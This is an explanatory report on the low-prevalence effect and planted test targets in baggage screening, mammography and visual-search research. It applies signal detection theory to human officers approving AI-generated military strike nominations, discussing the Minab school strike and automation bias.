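# The low-prevalence effect and planted test targets, from baggage screening to weapon approval

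## What the low-prevalence effect and planted test targets are

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It matters in jobs where someone inspects many items to find the few that pose a problem. An airport baggage screener, for example, looks at X-ray images of bags for hours and almost never sees a bomb. An officer who approves or rejects strikes nominated by software has a similar job if the software is usually right, because the officer has to catch the few nominations that should be rejected.

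The officer's job is the newer of the two. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, puts strike planning into one drag-and-drop program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval is no safeguard when the officer gives it without examining the evidence, a habit this report calls reflexive approval.

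Many airports use planted tests to address the problem in baggage screening. Software inserts stored X-ray images of threats into the images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A military could similarly place nominations it knows to be invalid in the officer's queue. Most of the evidence on whether that would expose or reduce reflexive approval comes from other kinds of work, so the terms need to keep the same meaning from one job to the other.

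### Four outcomes and two measures

In a search task, a target is the thing the observer must find, and prevalence is the share of examined items that contain one. Matthew Cain of Harvard Medical School illustrates prevalence with 20 bags that hold guns or knives. Their prevalence is 50% in a stack of 40 bags and 2% in a stack of 1,000, even though the weapons are the same and no better hidden in the larger stack.

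Suppose an observer searches the stack of 1,000, finds 14 of the 20 weapons and raises 10 false alarms. The numbers are invented, but a 30% miss rate is common for rare targets in the laboratory. The table sorts the observer's answers into the four possible outcomes and gives the officer's equivalent of each.

| Outcome | Bag search | Approval queue | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Weapon present, screener reports it | Nomination invalid, officer rejects it | 14 |
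| Miss | Weapon present, screener passes the bag | Nomination invalid, officer approves it | 6 |
| False alarm | No weapon, screener reports one | Nomination valid, officer rejects it | 10 |
| Correct rejection | No weapon, screener passes the bag | Nomination valid, officer approves it | 970 |

"Correct rejection" is an awkward name for approving a valid strike. It means the observer has correctly rejected the idea that a target is present.

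This observer gave the right answer 984 times in 1,000, but someone who passed every bag without looking would have been right 980 times. When targets are rare, overall accuracy barely measures how careful someone is. An officer who approves every nomination unread will have an excellent record until someone checks the invalid nominations separately. Researchers therefore use the miss rate (6 of 20) and the false alarm rate (10 of 980).

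An observer who misses six weapons in twenty may find weapons hard to tell from hair dryers and umbrellas, or may tell them apart fairly well but want to be very sure before stopping the line. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, has a separate measure for each possibility. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well an observer can tell targets from non-targets, regardless of the observer's bias. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a target. A conservative criterion leads to more misses and fewer false alarms.

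Under the theory's usual assumptions, an observer with the same sensitivity as the one in the table, but no bias toward either answer, would find about 18 of the 20 weapons and stop about 76 harmless bags instead of 10. This observer is no better at telling weapons from harmless items, and finds more weapons only by being more willing to stop a bag.

Most of the low-prevalence effect is a change of this sort. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons of low and medium prevalence from 29 publications. Observers became much more conservative when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the average may be somewhat inflated, though there is little doubt about its direction.

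When targets are rarer, people also look at fewer of the objects in each image and answer "nothing here" sooner, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research. The quitting threshold is how long an observer searches before deciding that nothing is there. For the officer, it is the time spent on a file before approving it. Reflexive approval is the extreme case, in which that time is almost nothing.

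### From bags to strikes

In the approval queue, invalid nominations are the rare items to find, and a miss means approving one. The word "target" can be confusing here because soldiers use it for the thing they intend to strike, which in this queue is a nomination. In the searcher's sense, the target is a nomination that should be rejected, such as a school that a database lists as a barracks.

The analogy assumes that invalid nominations are rare. If the software were wrong a third of the time, the officer would see bad nominations all day, and careless approvals would need another explanation. The analogy also has to hold despite three differences between the two jobs.

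One difference is that a machine has already labelled the item. A bag reaches the screener because a passenger put it on a belt, whereas a nomination reaches the officer because software selected it as worth striking. Airports have narrowed this gap with software that marks areas of a cabin bag's image that might contain explosives, as described in *Science & Security* (2021), CASRA's newsletter on security research. But those marks point the screener to a possible target, while a nomination implies that the officer has nothing to find.

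The evidence that a nomination is invalid may also lie outside the file, in another database or in a photograph that nobody requested. In baggage screening, a bomb in a bag is somewhere in the X-ray image, even if it is hard to see. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed scores of children. Satellite images had shown new walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor reported that reviewers who had outdated information and no comparison of current and older images would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, so the strike is evidence about human review, not about the error rate of nominating software.

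Other reports suggest that evidence was available before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the school. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried warnings to re-verify the old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the file held no sign of the school, even the most careful reader would have approved the strike, and everyone involved would have passed a test of careful reading. If the warnings were in the platform, a lack of information was not the main problem.

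The consequences of a miss also differ. A weapon that gets past a screener causes harm only if its owner uses it, while approving an invalid nomination leads toward an attack on people who should not be attacked. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from Barisha, Syria, in 2019. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI in targeting, detected a vehicle that human observers had not spotted, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, so whether this was a miss in the sense of the table remains in dispute. The difference in consequences also affects testing, because a screener can overlook a fictional bomb without causing harm, but a planted nomination needs a reliable safeguard to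 stop it before a strike.

### Three effects that look similar

Rarity is only one reason people overlook things in long, dull work, and three others could affect the same officer on the same night.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in a person's ability to detect targets the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of it with experiments from 1948 onward. He had people monitor a clock-like device for an occasional double step of the pointer, and they detected fewer of these after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reports that a telephone call or a half-hour break could restore their performance. The low-prevalence effect is instead a difference in detection between searches with rare targets and searches with common ones, and it can occur even when the observer is fresh.

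The tasks also differ, because signals in vigilance experiments come and go, whereas a screening image stays until the observer chooses to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. The vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time, may also have different components from the low-prevalence effect. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of briefly shown images for the few that stayed on the screen slightly longer, with target probabilities of 10, 15 and 20%. Their criterion became more conservative during the session, as it does when targets are rare, but their sensitivity also fell. After 75 years, researchers still disagree about how much lost sensitivity contributes to the vigilance decrement in general.

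Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite other evidence, or without looking at that evidence. The usual formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* cites from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias covers errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a machine's bad advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both among participants who prescribed drugs with the help of software that issued safety alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants overlooked 28.7% more errors than they did with no software. An officer who approves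 a bad nomination because the software proposed it makes an error of commission, and could do so even if bad nominations were common.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed users who received permission warnings over three weeks and found that they heeded them less and less. The decline was slower when the warnings changed their appearance, so some of the inattention must have come from the prompt looking the same each time. An officer who sees an identical approval screen for the four-hundredth time might also pay less attention to it, whatever the nominations are like.

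A log entry showing an invalid nomination approved in four seconds is consistent with any of these causes, but their remedies are not interchangeable. A break helps a tired watcher but doesn't make invalid nominations less rare, and redesigning the prompt doesn't correct misplaced trust in the software. Planting invalid nominations acts most directly on rarity.

### What planted targets are for

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) gives three reasons airports plant targets. Planting raises prevalence, so screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would. It gives screeners feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. It also lets the airport measure performance, because the airport knows where every planted threat is and can count how many each screener finds. At many airports under EU rules,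 a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

Official descriptions often group these purposes together, but a programme can achieve one and fail at another. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined prevalence and feedback in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They mixed 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which held a target. This raised the overall prevalence to 25%, and people also found more of the ordinary targets. After further experiments, they concluded that the benefit came from a change in how common targets seemed, not from feedback alone, and that the planted targets had to closely resemble the real ones.

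Feedback can make detection worse. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, observers who were told after every item whether they had been right showed a larger conservative shift than observers who were told nothing. This is probably because, when targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Similarly, an officer who heard only how each ordinary approval turned out would mostly hear that it had been fine. Observers who get feedback only on planted targets instead learn each time that there was something to find.

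*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, in earlier experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets but also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. Planting targets is also not necessarily better than the alternatives. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting catch trials (planted test cases) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

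Planted targets may mismeasure performance because people can recognise them as tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that professional screeners at a European airport judged 34% of the planted images they rated to have a visible flaw or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who spots fakes by their oddness will have a high hit rate that is weak evidence of their ability to detect real bombs. Similarly, the officer's rejection of a planted invalid nomination is good evidence of care only if the nomination looked like all the others. Approving one is good evidence of reflexive approval only if the file contained enough to show that the nomination was invalid.

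## Why an observer who rarely sees a target misses more of them

When targets are rare, it can be sensible for an observer to become less willing to report one. If almost every item is harmless, a doubtful-looking item probably is too, so an observer who wants to make few mistakes should usually let it pass. Signal detection theory includes a formula for the best criterion based on this reasoning.

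### The best criterion for a rare target

The theory assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence, x, that a target is present. Targets produce more evidence on average, but both kinds of item vary, so some umbrellas look more suspicious than some guns. On the usual scale, the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −d′/2 for harmless items and +d′/2 for targets. The observer reports a target when x is above the criterion, c. A criterion of zero lies halfway between the two centres and favours neither answer.

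At any x, the target curve is e^(d′x) times as high as the harmless curve. Reporting a target is the better choice when this ratio is greater than

β = (odds against a target) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The best criterion is the point where the two are equal, e^(d′c) = β, which gives

c = ln(β) / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives an equivalent formula for researchers who study mood disorders. The "cost" of an error is how much worse it is than the right answer.

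An observer with a d′ of 2.5, for whom misses and false alarms are equally bad, catches 89% of targets at 50% prevalence, where the odds are even, β is 1 and c is 0. At 2% prevalence the odds against a target are 49 to 1, so β is 49. Dividing its natural logarithm, 3.89, by d′ gives a c of 1.56. The average target produces evidence of 1.25, which is below this criterion, so the observer catches only 38% of targets. False alarms fall to 0.25% of harmless items.

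Now suppose prevalence is still 2% but the observer acts as though it were 10%. The criterion is then 0.88, the share of targets caught rises to 64%, and the false-alarm rate rises to 1.7%. The table gives the counts for 1,000 items, 20 of which are targets.

| Prevalence the observer acts on | Criterion | Targets caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | 1.56 | 8 | 2 |
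| 10% | 0.88 | 13 | 16 |
| 50% | 0 | 18 | 104 |

The observer in the top row misses most of the targets but still makes the fewest mistakes, 14 or 15 in total. Acting on 10% produces about 23 mistakes, more than the 20 that result from passing every item without checking it.

Real prevalence can be far lower than 2%. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites one reported gun per 116,394 airport screenings, though nobody knows how many guns got through. At that prevalence, an observer with the same sensitivity who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would catch about 3 of every 10,000 guns.

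### Why a high cost of misses does not fully offset rarity

Nobody wants a screener to work that way, because missing a gun is much worse than searching a harmless bag. The formula can include this difference by giving misses more weight than false alarms. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the weighting exactly cancels the 49-to-1 odds against a target at 2% prevalence, and the best criterion returns to zero. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the best observer catches about 15 of the 20 targets and raises 29 false alarms.

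If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the observer should catch practically every target but also stop nearly half of the harmless items. An officer who followed this rule would reject nearly half of all valid strike nominations. If better evidence raised d′ from 2.5 to 4, the officer would reject about 11% of them with the same weighting.

People generally move their criterion toward the value the formula gives, but not far enough. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which people told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high tone. The best criterion was −0.4, but the healthy group averaged −0.13, about a third of that. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports the same shortfall whether experimenters changed how often each answer was right or how much it paid.

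One likely reason is that people trust weak evidence too much. The formula divides by d′, so an observer who can barely tell targets from non-targets should rely heavily on odds and costs. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, participants with and without autism fell further short of the best criterion as the images became fainter. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a simulated patrol task in which one kind of error had grave consequences. Participants had little or no useful memory of the items, so the safe course was to give the cautious answer nearly every time. They still made the grave error at average rates of 25% or more, even when they received admonishing feedback after each one. Adding a financial penalty had little further effect.

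Underreacting to rarity helps an observer catch targets, as the table shows, while underreacting to costs lets more of them through. If people underreacted equally to both, the two mistakes could cancel out. In practice rarity probably has the stronger influence, because an observer experiences it with every item but may know the cost of a miss only from a briefing. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* notes that people underuse base rates they read in a summary but respond to those they encounter directly.

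In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) had 48 students search a virtual burning building for explosive cylinders. Students who had trained with many hazards still removed too many harmless cylinders after being told, correctly, that there would be fewer hazards.

Screeners also see the effects of stopping a harmless bag, such as a longer queue, but usually notice nothing when they miss a gun, even though a miss is the more serious error. Immediate consequences do seem to matter, since larger rewards for rare targets reduced the low-prevalence effect in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

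### Two thresholds

So far the observer has made one decision about each item, but a screener searching a bag of many objects also has to decide which ones to examine and when to stop. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that rarity affects two separate thresholds. In their model, the observer examines objects one at a time and reports a target if one meets the decision criterion. If the search reaches the quitting threshold first, the observer answers that there is no target. When targets are rare, the decision criterion becomes more conservative and the quitting threshold falls.

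Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence gradually over a long run of searches. Observers' criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity and the time they took to find a target did not. A change in one overall criterion would not explain the shorter searches at low prevalence, so Wolfe and Van Wert rejected models that relied on that change alone.

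The two thresholds lead to different kinds of miss. An observer can look straight at a gun and decide it is a hair dryer, or stop before looking at the gun at all. Hit and false alarm rates alone cannot separate these, because the usual calculation of c treats the whole bag as one decision. Eye tracking can. In an earlier experiment by Chad Peltier and Mark Becker with 10% prevalence, which the 2024 paper describes, observers had never looked at the target in 76% of misses. The rest were targets they had looked at and failed to report. (A few misses may also be motor errors, where a hand used to pressing "absent" presses it too soon.)

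How long past targets took to find also affects the quitting threshold. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers tracked people's eyes and secretly added a target to the display partway through a search. When targets tended to appear after two seconds rather than four, people examined fewer objects before giving up when there was no target. Their "absent" answers came more than three seconds, or 25%, sooner than in a control experiment in which no target was added mid-search.

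An officer approving strikes can make the corresponding mistakes by misjudging the satellite image after opening it, or by approving the strike without opening it. A stricter standard for what counts as an invalid nomination would not help an officer who never opens the image.

### An activation threshold

Some searches can't be stopped early, such as when a sonar operator watches a continuous display and responds only when something appears. If most misses come from stopping early, rare targets should raise the miss rate much less in such a task. Becker and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 193 people online, who looked for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. Some saw a series of still displays, while others watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target.

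The drifting display did not reduce the effect. Across both versions, people detected 48.4% of targets at 40% prevalence and 43.5% at 10%, and the difference was similar in each version. In a second experiment, everyone searched for both letters, one present in 40% of displays and the other in 10%. Half of the displays therefore contained a target, so nobody had a reason to quit sooner for the rare letter. People still detected the rare letter less often, 36.8% of the time against 41.4% for the common one.

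They favour an explanation based on an earlier stage of search. A quick scan of the whole scene gives each object a level of activation, which depends on how conspicuous it is and how much it resembles the target. The observer looks closely only at objects above an activation threshold. If rarity raises that threshold, the observer examines fewer objects, whether they are still or moving. In a still display, the observer also stops sooner because fewer objects seem worth examining, so a high activation threshold would partly explain a low quitting threshold.

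An explanation based on activation fits moving displays better than quitting does, but the experiments did not measure activation. The differences were only about five percentage points, so a moderate difference between still and moving displays could have gone unnoticed. Becker and colleagues also did not track eye movements and could not rule out that people "quit" the moving task by looking away. Greater reluctance to call each object a target could also explain the results. They doubted that this was the whole explanation because observers in the earlier study had never looked at most of the targets they missed, but that study used still displays.

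*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also reports an effect of rarity in a task without separate trials, with no change in false alarms. It suggests that in ordinary search, people sometimes guess that a display holds a target because most earlier displays did. People who are waiting for a target to appear have no reason to guess this way. The approval queue is closer to ordinary search, since every nomination requires an answer.

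Another possibility is that the observer's mind has wandered from the task. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* takes this view. If it is correct, the thresholds matter less than whether the observer was paying attention.

### When rarity widens the category

In some tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range began to fall, from 50% to 6%. People started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when the experimenters warned them that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered $10 to the most consistent participants.

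The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change. It also appeared in a task much closer to reviewing nominations, in which participants acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. An officer who reacted the same way would become stricter about borderline nominations as bad ones became rare.

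One explanation is that people judge each item against others they have seen recently, so a bluish-purple dot looks bluer after a long run of purple ones. Albrecht and Spektor discuss this account in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) but doubt that it explains everything, since in studies of body size the effect appeared in judgments of women but not of men. They also point out that a system that learns to minimise errors should favour the common category. A small neural network they trained did so, correctly identifying only 61% of rare items but nearly all common ones.

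Feedback explains much of the conflict between Levari and colleagues' result and the low-prevalence effect. Levari and colleagues never told participants whether they were right, whereas many search experiments do. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with and without feedback, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue when they got feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more when they didn't.

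Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady but monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and loosen their criterion. With feedback, they notice that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". People who did the feedback version first tended to keep their conservative criterion after the feedback stopped.

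The reversal is less certain in visual search. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) compared searches for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. With feedback, people missed a larger share of targets at 20% prevalence and gave up sooner. Without feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses or search time, but false alarms increased. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the conservative shift without reversing it. They add that laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect of rarity in jobs where feedback is scarce. This applies to an officer who seldom learns which approvals were wrong, unless training with answers at a realistic prevalence has already made the officer's criterion conservative.

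### What planted targets should do

On the criterion account, planted targets work by raising prevalence. Adding 89 of them to the 1,000 items in the example would raise it from 2% to 10%. An observer who adjusted fully would then catch 13 of the 20 real targets instead of 8 and raise 16 false alarms instead of 2, with no gain in sensitivity. The observer would also catch 64% of the planted targets, which would overstate their performance in a queue without planted targets, where they would catch only 38% of targets. If missing a planted target has consequences, such as retraining, the observer also has a stronger reason to avoid misses, which should lower the criterion further.

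Planted targets help only if the higher prevalence they create also changes how people judge real targets. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people alternate between two searches and changed the prevalence in only one. The change affected the other search when the items in the two searches looked alike, but not when they looked different. An officer who can recognise a planted nomination could therefore treat it strictly and remain lenient with the rest.

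If rarity mainly lowers the quitting threshold, planted targets should make people search longer when nothing is there. The probe-trial experiments by Becker and colleagues are consistent with this, since "absent" answers took 2.99 seconds on average in blocks with an intervention and 2.76 seconds in control blocks. Easy planted targets might shorten searches, though, because people learn to give up sooner when they usually find targets quickly. For example, an officer could learn to check only the first page of a nomination if the planted ones have obvious errors there.

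The activation account gives a reason to vary the planted targets. In the 2024 experiment with two letters, observers still missed the rare letter at a higher rate than the frequent one. Planting guns might likewise do little to help screeners detect bombs, and planting nominations with wrong coordinates might do little to help reviewers detect a barracks that has become a school.

When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, people became less willing to call a dot blue. If the same concept change occurs in officers, planting invalid nominations without feedback could make them more lenient toward borderline cases. Telling officers about each planted nomination they approved might prevent this, but Lyu and colleagues, who discuss inserting known cases into medical work, caution that the effects of such intermittent feedback are unknown.

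## Laboratory measurements of how often rare targets are missed

The best-known measurement of the low-prevalence effect is in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner. Twelve observers looked for tools in displays that roughly imitated X-rayed bags, with semi-transparent objects on a noisy background. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

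Participants also answered "absent" sooner when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that a long run of correct "absent" answers speeds people up until they stop searching sooner than the average time it takes to find a target.

Other laboratories have recorded miss rates of 40% or more at prevalences of 10% and below, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Experiments at very low prevalence take a lot of work because a thousand displays at 1% prevalence contain only ten targets. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that cancer is found in three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America.

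### Hasty key presses

Someone who has answered "absent" fifty times in a row may press the same key again out of habit and notice the target a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that such errors explained most of the low-prevalence effect. They had 20 young adults search for tools among toys, clothing, birds, fruit and vegetables. Half could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next display. Everyone saw 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%, and knew in advance roughly how common tools would be. The table gives the share of tools they missed.

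| Prevalence | Group without the correction key | Group with the key, first answers | Group with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The two groups' first answers were about equally bad. Corrections removed roughly two-thirds of the increase in misses between 50% and 2% prevalence, and 94% of all corrections fixed a miss. People without the key also seem to have noticed some of their mistakes, because they slowed down by an average of 161 milliseconds after missing a rare tool, even though nobody told them they had missed it.

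Fleck and Mitroff's data don't fully support their conclusion that prevalence does not affect the error rate in searches that people can correct. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% after corrections. The group had ten people, and each saw only 20 tools at the lowest prevalence, so a real increase of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Their observers searched simulated X-ray images of bags and could correct their answers, but still missed a larger share of the weapons when weapons were rare.

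Anina Rich and colleagues had already found in 2008, in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, that the explanation depends on the difficulty of the search. When the target stood out, the extra misses looked like slips of the hand, and making people wait before answering removed the effect. When people had to examine the objects closely, they stopped looking too early, and the wait did not help. The eye-tracking experiment by Peltier and Becker also counts against haste as a general explanation, because people cannot correct a miss if they never looked at the target.

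An undo button or a short delay before the approval key works could catch a strike approval that the officer immediately regrets, but neither would help if the officer has not read the file.

### Sixty-two comparisons

Experiments with ten or twelve people cannot establish how general the effect is, so Caruso and colleagues screened 1,948 articles for search experiments that compared low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%). The 62 comparisons they kept, from 29 publications, used letters, shapes, photographs of objects, simulated bags and medical images. For each comparison, they calculated how much the observers' criterion and sensitivity changed.

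They expressed each change as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.8 is large. The average g for the criterion was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). It is negative because they subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one, and the criterion is higher when targets are rare. If people's criteria follow a bell curve, the average observer at low prevalence is more reluctant to report a target than about 96% of observers at medium prevalence.

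For sensitivity, g was 0.13 (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Sensitivity may therefore fall slightly when targets are rare, but the loss would be small compared with the change in criterion.

Individual studies varied widely around these averages. Caruso and colleagues estimated that 95% of future studies would have a g for the criterion between −3.50 and −0.10. A new experiment should therefore find that people become more conservative, but the shift could be very large or barely noticeable. For sensitivity the range was −0.66 to 0.92, so single studies will sometimes find a clear change in either direction.

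Hasty key presses and early quitting also raise the calculated criterion, because they add misses without adding false alarms. The meta-analysis therefore cannot separate their effects from the effect of reluctance to report a doubtful object.

### What makes the shift larger

Feedback after every item was associated with a shift 0.97 larger on the same scale, a difference more than half the size of the average effect. On its own, this result would be weak evidence. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86, and Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such analyses, of which about one in 20 would look significant by chance if only prevalence mattered.

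Direct comparisons strengthen the case that feedback contributes to the prevalence effect. Van Wert and colleagues found a smaller effect without feedback than Wolfe's group had found in 2007 with feedback in a very similar task. Caruso and colleagues also describe a face-matching study in which people had to notice when two photographs showed different people. Rare mismatches caused extra misses only when participants received feedback.

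Feedback may have to be immediate to have this effect. Summaries at the end of a block of searches made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of their effect came from one publication. Researchers have hardly studied the situation of an officer who receives a monthly report on approvals.

The shift was also larger when prevalence dropped further, by about 0.05 for each additional percentage point between the two conditions. The gaps ranged from 25 to 48 points, so the studies with the widest gap should show a shift about 1.2 larger than those with the narrowest. The relationship looked linear, which suggests that people adjust gradually to how common targets are, with no threshold below which they start treating them as rare. Most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%, though, and few were above 10%.

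Expertise made no reliable difference. Radiologists and airport officers changed their criterion much as novices did, and so did the experts in a 2025 study of blood cells when they received feedback. Becker and colleagues cite other studies that found the low-prevalence effect in radiologists, newly trained airport officers and drivers. Training alone is therefore no reason to expect professionals reviewing an approval queue to behave differently from students looking for a T.

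The average shift of 1.80 is probably too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a pattern confirmed by a statistical test, which could mean that small studies with unimpressive results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely reason, and they point out that a few missing null results could not cancel an effect this large. They also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the publications did not report enough data.

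In the larger online experiments that Becker and colleagues published in 2024, rarity lowered detection by only about five percentage points, which fits a more modest estimate. Participants got no feedback, and the gap in prevalence was narrower than in most of the pooled studies, so the small difference doesn't show that the pooled average is wrong, only that rarity doesn't always make the miss rate several times higher, as it did in the 2005 experiment.

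### Mind wandering and sensitivity

Sensitivity was stable in the pooled studies, which counts against the view that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, at either 10% or 50% prevalence. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

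People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. Once the researchers included mind wandering in their statistical models, prevalence usually added little to the prediction. But people whose minds had wandered also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity was lower. Rarity typically leads to more misses and fewer false alarms, so mind wandering can add to the misses but does not produce this pattern by itself.

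The reports of mind wandering may also result partly from people missing targets. At low prevalence, people reported more mind wandering after displays that contained a T, but not clearly more after the far more numerous displays without one. Someone who has just found a T may be more inclined to say they were thinking about the search. The researchers concluded, more cautiously than their title suggests, that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

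### Targets rarer than one in a hundred

The pooled experiments stop at 1% prevalence, but some threats are much rarer than that. Measuring how often people miss such rare targets takes a very large number of searches. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect X-rayed bags for illegal items.

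Players had to look out for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. They found these rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%.

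The comparison is less controlled than in the 2005 experiment, where the same kinds of tools were common in one condition and rare in the other. In the game, the rare and common items were different objects. Players had less practice at recognising the rare ones, some of which may also have been harder to see. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however, because the results for many items fit a curve closely.

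These frequencies are for individual items, and a category of targets can be more common than any one item in it. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of mammography, where about 0.5% of images show cancer but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of it. Similarly, 2% of strike nominations might be invalid while only a tiny fraction are schools recorded as military buildings.

An officer would also be searching for a broad category, "anything that makes this strike unlawful", and rarity seems to do more harm in such searches than when people know exactly which object they want. *How did I miss that?* describes searches in which people looked for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain categories. They missed 23% of the category targets when these were as common as the specific ones. When only a fifth of the targets were category targets, they missed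 37.5% of them, but 5% of the specific objects.

### Known cancers in a working clinic

Most of these measurements come from people who knew they were in an experiment. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) took theirs in a hospital and reported them in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, under fictitious names, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Fifty showed cancer and 50 came from women who had remained healthy for at least two years. They added the cases slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case.

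The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

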